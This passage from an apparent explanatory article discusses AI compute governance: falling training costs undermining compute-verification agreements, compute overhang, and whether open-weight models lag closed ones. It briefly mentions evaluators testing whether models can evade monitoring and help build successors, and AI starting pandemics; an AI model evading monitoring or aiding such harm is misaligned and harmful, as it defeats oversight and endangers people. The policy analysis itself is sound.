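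Kaplan's disclosure renewed this debate. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replied that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. He estimated that newer methods might reduce the computing needed to train a model like Fable 5 to about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still a great deal. But the amount needed keeps falling. At the sixfold yearly reduction that Ho and colleagues estimated, training that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take about 5 × 10²³ in three years, less than Llama 3.1 8B required.

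A limit on training computation can also miss gains in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because of improvements in the later stage. Anthropic proposes that independent evaluators inside the companies test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. These tests don't depend on the size of the computer, but they work only for developers the evaluators know about. According to 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

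The computing power AGI needs also affects how much time people would have to adapt to it. The world makes more and better chips every year, so if the software for AGI arrives late, people could immediately run it on a huge stock of existing chips, called a compute overhang. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner could therefore be safer. Byrnes thinks it is too late for this argument if a gaming PC can run AGI. The 130,000 cards could run 130,000 human-level systems by his estimate but only 36 by the Metaculus median, so the argument is stronger if Metaculus is right.

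### Will larger systems stay ahead?

Even if a gaming PC could run a human-level system, a data centre could run a smarter one, or thousands of copies of the same one. Some people conclude from this that the balance of power matters more than what a small machine can do, and that responsible organisations with large computers could protect everyone else.

Byrnes doubts that they would. He compares the situation to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions haven't banned it, because they disagree, fail to coordinate or aren't trying. He also thinks an AI's ability to start a pandemic depends on how capable it is in absolute terms, so a smarter AI elsewhere doesn't remove the danger.

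The lead is also currently short. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed ones in December 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for computer hacking. These open models need server hardware, so models that run on a gaming PC are further behind.

Whether such a lead is enough depends on the threat. Six months gives software companies time to find and fix many of the flaws that a weaker model could exploit later. The same lead is much less useful against a new virus, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people usually takes longer, and defenders may not know which virus to prepare for.
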